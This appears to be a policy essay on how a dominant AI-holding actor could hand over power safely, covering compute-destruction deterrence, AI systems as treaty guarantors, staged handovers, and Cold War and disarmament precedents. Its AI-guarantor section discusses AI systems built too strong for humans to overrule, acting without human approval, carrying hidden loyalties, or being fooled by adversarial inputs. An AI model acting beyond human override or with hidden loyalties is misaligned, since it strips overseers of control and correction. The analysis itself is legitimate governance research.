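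Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, describes a second method in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Designers could make each country's new chips stop working unless its rival keeps sending them a code. He recommends using both methods because somebody might hack the codes. Only chips built after the deal would be at risk, so if the deal collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had when they signed it. He wants destruction to be bloodless but very costly, so that neither government would resort to it over a tariff dispute.

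In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the threat is weaker because carrying it out would also hurt the punisher. The fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking first could here keep a government from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy, or the United States could soon rebuild.

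China would have little time to decide. Davidson calculates from the scenario's figures that by 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power, enough to make an explosive burst of AI progress 25 times faster. A burst that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks, so a few days of hesitation could be fatal. Kokotajlo concedes that governments might back down if the danger seemed modest, but replies that they would act if they were frightened enough. He adds that several slower and more open years would still have left the world better off.

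Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerability need not bring stability. A government with nuclear weapons on submarines can afford to wait when it suspects an attack, because those weapons can survive a first strike. Data centres within easy reach of a rival cannot, so in a crisis each government would be tempted to seize, sabotage or destroy the other's before losing its own, perhaps because of a false alarm. Kokotajlo's plan reduces the temptation to seize data centres, because the owner would wreck the chips first, but it does not remove the danger of a false alarm.

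Evidence of a breach would also be less clear than a missile on a radar screen. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares the arrangement to a nuclear warning system that relied on a panel of quarrelling experts, and adds that the plan has no agreed way to settle disputes short of destruction. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had deliberately left this open and would welcome a better design, but thought that openness and the threat of destruction would improve on the present even without one.

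The host countries might not cooperate either. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi), Kyle Corbitt doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres when Canada was chosen because it made an easy target. Kokotajlo says the two governments could choose other hosts, and that countries with no AI industry might welcome the influence.

### When one side used to be dominant

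These objections concern two countries of roughly similar strength. The device raises a further problem when a dominant actor is stepping back, because it restores the balance of power that existed before the deal.

In Davidson's scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power by 2040 and China has 20%. Each also stores chips from before the deal where the other can't destroy them. The United States holds 80% of this stored computing power and China holds 8%. If everything else were destroyed, the United States would have ten times as much computing power as China, up from less than twice as much.

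After a shutdown, the imbalance would be even greater, because the stabilizing actor might own nearly all the world's working AI chips. If it stored them while everyone else's new chips could be destroyed, it could regain dominance by wrecking the deal. It would have to destroy its old chips, or put them within other governments' reach, before the device could be safe for anyone else.

Even then, the device would do little to keep the actor's people out of prison. Kokotajlo wants governments to use it only against a threat worse than losing much of their economy, and the trial of a few executives would not be that serious. Compute destruction is better suited to stopping the successors from starting a new race than to protecting the actor that handed them power.

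### AI systems that protect every party

A guarantor that did not fear for its own economy would not have this difficulty. David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but was writing in a personal capacity, suggested in 2026 that AI systems could be such guarantors. He thinks it likely that within our lifetimes one country, coalition or AI will gain something like a worldwide monopoly on military force. He finds this alarming and would prefer governments to pause AI development first. If a monopoly emerges anyway, he wants the winners to stop building more capable AI and use the AI they already have to keep the peace.

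The AI systems would prevent anyone from building superintelligence or other terrible weapons, and stop the major powers from invading one another. They would also guarantee the sovereignty of every country that joined. Nuclear powers that disarmed might receive a larger share of resources than similar countries without nuclear weapons. Those that refused would lose the use of their weapons anyway, perhaps because tiny drones would cut the wires, so a nuclear power's consent to disarm would not be entirely free.

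Matolcsi's proposal fits a stabilizing actor better than Plan A does, because it assumes one side is already dominant. A state that gave up its dominance could rely on the same protection from invasion as everyone else. A company's executives would need more, because protection from invasion wouldn't prevent their prosecution. If the AI systems also blocked arrests, they would be overruling courts, which goes well beyond the limited task Matolcsi proposes.

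Matolcsi warns that the arrangement would be stable only if the AI systems were too strong for humans to overrule. They would have to be able to stop a country from leaving the deal and switching off the monitoring on its territory. The actor would then have handed its dominance to machines, and a fault in them could be permanent. Matolcsi thinks the task is simple enough that this risk is tolerable. He says there are people he would trust to do it even if there were a billion copies of them, and that building AI systems as trustworthy as those people seems much easier than building a safe superintelligence.

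Matolcsi suggests that the major powers could switch the AI systems off if they all agreed. If each of five powers independently had an 80% chance of recognising a serious fault and voting to act, the chance that all five would do so is only 33%. Requiring just four votes would raise it to 74%, but four governments could then also remove the protection from the fifth, which might be the former stabilizing actor.

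AI systems could have a narrower role. In the later years of the scenario in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, trusted AI systems have the final say over nuclear weapons but human leaders still make policy. If a leader tried to launch missiles in a coup, the AI would refuse. An AI that can only refuse is much less dangerous than one with an army, although a system that physically controls missiles might be able to launch them too. Davidson goes further and suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would solve the problem of governments losing their nerve, but would make the false alarms Friedman discusses more dangerous.

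Developers train the behaviour of today's leading AI systems into numerical weights rather than writing it line by line, and an inspector cannot tell what a system will do by reading those weights. This undermines one reason some people expect AI systems to be more trusted parties to a deal than humans. They reason that a human negotiator can hide an intention to cheat, whereas others could inspect an AI system's code.

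For the claim to hold, inspectors would have to predict from the weights how a system would act in a crisis, including one unlike anything in its training. They would also need proof that the system they examined was the one controlling the weapons. Progress on the second problem may come sooner. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could probably check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would use special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified, where they could run checks without exposing their secrets.

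Inspection could also make the guarantor easier to defeat. A government that could study every detail of the system could search for inputs that fool it, and Davidson fears that cheats would use millions of expert-level AI systems for a similar search. Finally, no single party could be allowed to change the system after the inspection, though somebody would have to be able to repair it.

If all this were possible, an AI guarantor would have one advantage over a government, because no election or coup would replace it with somebody who had never made the promise. But if the stabilizing actor had built it, everyone else would suspect it of hidden loyalty to the actor, and if the actor's former victims had built it, the actor would suspect it of hidden loyalty to them. The two sides could build it together, or use several independently trained systems to watch one another, but systems trained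 in similar ways might share faults.

### A worked package

None of these protections passes all four tests, so a practical guarantee has to combine several.

| Protection | Outlasts the handover? | Whom does it bind? | Can it be checked? | Can anyone use it to retake power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Until governments repeal it or withdraw | Governments that sign, and their courts | Arrests yes, covert attacks no | No |
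| Compensation | While payments continue | Those who accept the money | Yes | Only if the actor controls the fund |
| Outside guarantor | While it stays strong and willing | Weaker governments | Its forces yes, its resolve no | Yes, the guarantor |
| Retained deterrent | Until technology overtakes it | Governments, but not courts or assassins | Poorly, if it must stay hidden | Yes, the actor |
| Pledged assets | While the custodians hold firm | Those who made a pledge | Yes | Unlikely |
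| Compute destruction | While the new data centres remain exposed | Owners of new data centres | Data centres yes, breaches less clearly | Yes, if the actor keeps its old chips |
| AI guarantor | Possibly for good | Potentially every government | Not yet | Yes, the AI or whoever secretly controls it |

Suppose the actor is a company whose shutdown killed nobody, and it is handing its AI systems to eight governments. Before the handover, all eight pass laws granting immunity for the shutdown to everyone who worked on it, and agree that withdrawal takes ten years. The company dissolves, and independent trustees put its wealth into a permanent endowment for those it injured. A government that breaks the deal loses its share of the endowment and a large pledge that custodians hold in several countries.

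Inspectors make sure the company has kept no chips. Its former staff can live in whichever of the eight countries they trust most, with bodyguards but no other force. AI systems monitor the data centres and report to all eight governments, but control no weapons. Anyone who tries to retake power loses immunity.

Suppose that without a guarantee, the company's leaders expect a 25% chance of severe punishment and a 20% chance of a purely financial one. Then 160p + 80f is 56, above the limit of 20, so they stay. If the package lowers these chances to 6% and 10%, the total falls to 17.6 and they hand over power. This assumes that retirement is still worth 60 to them after the company's wealth has gone to the endowment.

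The weakest point is that one of the eight governments could use the AI systems to become dominant itself. It would then have no reason to fear losing its pledge or its share of the endowment, and the other seven could not enforce the treaty, so every part of the package would fail at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and a 50% chance that the new dominant power would severely punish the company's people. The overall chance of severe punishment then rises to 10.4%, the total rises to about 24, and the leaders stay. With the other numbers unchanged, they will leave only if they think the chance of a government becoming dominant is below about 4%.

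## Handing over power in steps

In the package for eight governments, the company gives up everything at once, so it has nothing left to withhold if one of them cheats. If both sides carried out the deal in stages, the company could discover a breach while it could still respond.

### Why small steps build trust

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If one pays first, the other can save a million by not paying. Both foresee this, so neither wants to go first. If they divide the money into many small contributions, each can test the other's good faith without ever risking more than one contribution.

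Suppose a stabilizing actor and a government each have five equally valuable items to give. The giver loses 3 on each item and the receiver gains 10. If each side gives one item per step, both gain a net 7 per step and 35 over all five. If they exchange everything at once, a side that cheats by keeping its own items gains an extra 15, and its honest partner loses 15. In five steps, a cheat gains only an extra 3 before the other side stops, and it loses the gains from every later step.

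| Step at which a party cheats | Saved by cheating | Later gains lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 28 |
| 2 | 3 | 21 |
| 3 | 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |

Both sides have a reason to be honest until the fifth and last step, when a cheat has no later gains to lose. But if both expect cheating at step five, they expect to gain nothing from that step, so a cheat at step four has nothing to lose either. The same reasoning applies to steps three, two and one, so the exchange never starts. In experiments with games of known length, people usually cooperate until near the end, so a real exchange might get further than this. But governments have far more at stake than volunteers in a laboratory, and may think further ahead.

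The exchange can work if each side still has something to lose at the last step. If each has left a pledge worth 4 with a custodian and forfeits it by cheating, then cheating at step five saves 3 but loses 4. Neither side gains by it, so the earlier steps hold too. If they exchanged everything at once, each pledge would have to be worth more than 15. Dividing the exchange into steps still requires an outside penalty, but a much smaller one.

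An uncertain ending can have the same effect. If the chance of another step is always above 30%, the expected later gains exceed the 3 saved by cheating. Trading partners can often count on such a chance, but a handover has to end at some point.

### When nobody can take a step back

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study exchanges in which neither side can take back what it has given. They mention disarmament as an example, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild. Each side can then punish cheating only by withholding later steps. If both cooperated fully at the start, they would have nothing left to withhold, so they have to begin with less.

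In one of their examples, cooperating at level c costs a party c²/2 in each round and gives its partner a benefit of c, so both do best when both cooperate at level 1. Each values the next round at 80% of the current one. By their formula, the most the two can sustain is 0.40 in the first round, then 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59, rising more and more slowly towards 0.80. They stop short of 1 because, near full cooperation, a further joint step brings almost no net gain, but a party that holds back still saves the cost of its own step. More patient parties get closer to 1 without reaching it.

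This happens even though the game has no fixed last round. Under different assumptions about costs and benefits, parties that are patient enough can get as close to full cooperation as they like, while less patient ones never cooperate at all. A handover enforced only by the promise of further steps could therefore stall while the actor still holds some of its power.

Small steps also help parties learn whether they can trust each other. *Starting Small and Commitment*, by the economist Joel Watson, models partners who don't know whether the other is trustworthy. They generally begin with low stakes and raise them over time, and the untrustworthy ones soon reveal themselves. Trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. A stabilizing actor should be more cautious than these partners, because a government that wanted only dominance might behave well until the step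 that would give it dominance.

### The American offer of 1946

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. Once the controls were working and punishments for violations were in place, countries would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones they had, and the authority would receive full information on how to produce atomic energy. No country could use a veto to protect a violator. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech.

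Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and only then consider how to enforce the ban, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. They would have had to destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and only the United States had any.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the American order of steps favoured the United States because it began with a survey of Soviet resources. Washington could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the plan before giving up much itself, which the paper calls a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards and that his government wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Gromyko's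 order favoured the Soviet Union, because the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

In December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

Other American plans divided the risk more evenly. In November 1945 the science adviser Vannevar Bush suggested sharing basic research first, then gradually combining inspections with exchanges of information, and finally converting the bombs to peaceful uses. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that none would be left far ahead if the system collapsed.

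A fairer order of steps probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away. In a debate recorded by the United Nations in about 1954, the Soviet side accepted the Western principle of disarming by stages. By then both sides had nuclear weapons, and they still failed to agree on a plan to abolish them.

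### Libya's exchange of weapons for trade

Muammar Gaddafi renounced his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes on 19 December 2003. In *Remarks on the Decision by Colonel Muammar Abu Minyar al-Qadhafi of Libya* (2003), President Bush replied that Libya's "good faith will be returned" and that it could regain "a secure and respected place among the nations", but he did not promise to protect Gaddafi's rule. In its statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Libya declares its intention to dismantle its Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), Libya mentioned only an assurance of American and British "good intentions".

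Accounts differ on whether Washington had offered anything more specific. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States* (2018) cites Flynt Leverett, a former White House official, who wrote that the United States had offered to lift sanctions if Libya verifiably dismantled its programmes. But the Arms Control Association also reported that, according to an American official, the two sides had not discussed specific benefits.

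Whatever Libya and the United States had agreed, they exchanged concessions in steps. The White House (2004) called its approach "careful, step-by-step", and the Middle East Policy Council published an argument for such a roadmap, based on concrete actions instead of promises. In January 2004 American officials flew about 25 tonnes of nuclear and missile documents and equipment out of Libya. In February the United States lifted its travel ban. By mid-March Libya had destroyed more than 3,300 empty chemical bombs and sent 13 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to Russia. Most trade resumed in April, and in September the United States lifted most of its remaining sanctions and released frozen Libyan assets.

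By late 2004 each side had received most of what it wanted. The NATO bombing that helped topple Gaddafi began more than six years later.

A slower schedule would have left Gaddafi with more equipment in 2011, but probably not with a bomb. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges and received only two, and inspectors found no evidence that it had begun building a weapon. It still had some chemical weapons when the war started, but they did not deter NATO. The more serious problem was that nobody had promised to stay out of a future war. Even if Western governments had made that promise in 2003, they would have had a strong reason to break it in 2011, when they feared a massacre in Benghazi.

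### Ukraine and South Africa

About 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia in batches, in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations and American money for dismantling. That December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council to help if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, although Russia has a veto there. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to send troops.

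The exchange of warheads for fuel worked because either side could have stopped after any batch. Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders had to hold after the last warheads left in 1996, when Ukraine had nothing more to withhold, and Russia broke it in Crimea in 2014.

In principle, Ukraine could have kept its last warheads until it had a treaty obliging other countries to defend it. But the United States did not want to offer one, and Ukraine was in an economic crisis and needed the fuel and money.

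Ukraine also never had full control of the weapons, because Moscow held the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers might have replaced the controls within a year or two, but they would then have had to maintain ageing warheads without Russia's factories. Many of the missiles were designed to reach the United States and were poorly suited to nearby targets in Russia. Ukraine therefore gave up a chance to develop a deterrent, not one it could already use. Physical possession still had value, since the other governments compensated Ukraine for giving it up.

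South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them without asking anyone for guarantees in return. F. W. de Klerk, who later failed to secure a broad amnesty for his own side, ended the programme soon after becoming president in 1989. By late 1991 technicians had taken the bombs apart and the country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk told the public about the programme only in 1993.

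Nobody attacked South Africa after it dismantled its bombs, but an attack was already unlikely because Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Soviet Union was collapsing. Since South Africa's safety didn't depend on a promise, its experience is little evidence of whether promises hold. It also kept the uranium from its bombs. Admitting inspectors before the dismantling would not have made South Africa safer, but it would have made their work easier, since they later had to reconstruct from records how much uranium the country had produced.

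### What the actor could give up first

A stabilizing actor's position would be more like Ukraine's than South Africa's, because those it had injured would still be there after the last step of the handover. Any plan for that handover is an inference from these cases and the models.

| Power | How to divide it | Could the actor take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI projects | Share data, then admit foreign staff, then give up sole control | It could cut off the data, but others would remember what they had learned |
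| Computing capacity | Transfer or destroy chips one data centre at a time | Only by force, unless the chips need a regular code to keep working |
| Model weights | Let others use a model, then share weaker models, then the strongest | It could withdraw access, but not copied weights |
| Weapons | Require other governments' consent to use them, then destroy them in batches | It could rebuild them, given time and materials |

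Shared monitoring and access to models are good early steps, because both sides need the monitoring to check everything that follows, and the actor can withdraw access if a government cheats. Sharing weights should come late, if at all, because a copy could leak. Governments could instead run the strongest models in a jointly controlled data centre where no government could copy the weights.

Both sides should give up something valuable at every stage. Each time the actor surrendered a data centre, for example, the governments could make another deposit towards their pledges or open more of their own sites to inspectors. Like Baruch, the actor might prefer to get everyone else's secrets first and make its own concessions last. Unlike Stalin, who built his own bomb in the meantime, the actor's rivals couldn't build their own AI, so they might have to accept. But they would have good reason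 to suspect that the actor meant to stop halfway.

The main weakness of the five-step example is that it treats equal numbers of chips as equal amounts of power. Suppose the actor owns all the world's AI computing capacity and gives one government a fifth of it at each step. After the third step, the government has 60% and the actor 40%. If the government could now seize the rest, it might gain far more than the 14 it expects from the last two steps. Walter's point about disarming parties applies here, since the actor can no longer defend itself.

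Dividing each step among eight governments would help. Each would receive 2.5% of the total computing capacity per step and end up with 12.5%, so none could dominate the others on capacity alone. But any five acting together would have 62.5%.

The actor could also transfer a narrow power first, such as the authority to inspect data centres and stop specific dangerous projects. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws on the events of 1946 to suggest that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible for superintelligence than a single powerful monopoly.

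### When to stop

The actor should halt the handover if a government bars inspectors, misses a deposit, moves to repeal its immunity law or acquires more than its share of chips. It should also halt if someone kills a former employee and the local police do not seriously investigate. The parties should agree on this list before the first step. Schelling advises tying threats to visible acts and leaving little room for judgement, because after a breach both sides may prefer to overlook it.

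Small breaches are harder to handle. Schelling notes that someone facing a large threat can avoid triggering it by acting in small increments. A government might delay inspectors by a day, then a week, then a month, without doing anything serious enough to end the deal. Small penalties would be more believable than a threat to end the deal. Each missed inspection could postpone the next transfer by another month.

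The actor should not be the only judge of whether a breach has occurred, since it could invent one to keep its power. An independent panel could decide, while everyone keeps what they have already received. The longest waiting periods should come before the transfers nobody can reverse.

An alarm should normally pause the handover rather than end it, because some alarms will be false. If each of five steps has a 10% chance of a false alarm and any alarm ends the handover for good, the chance of completing it is 59%. If a review identifies four out of five false alarms and lets the handover resume, the chance rises to about 90%.
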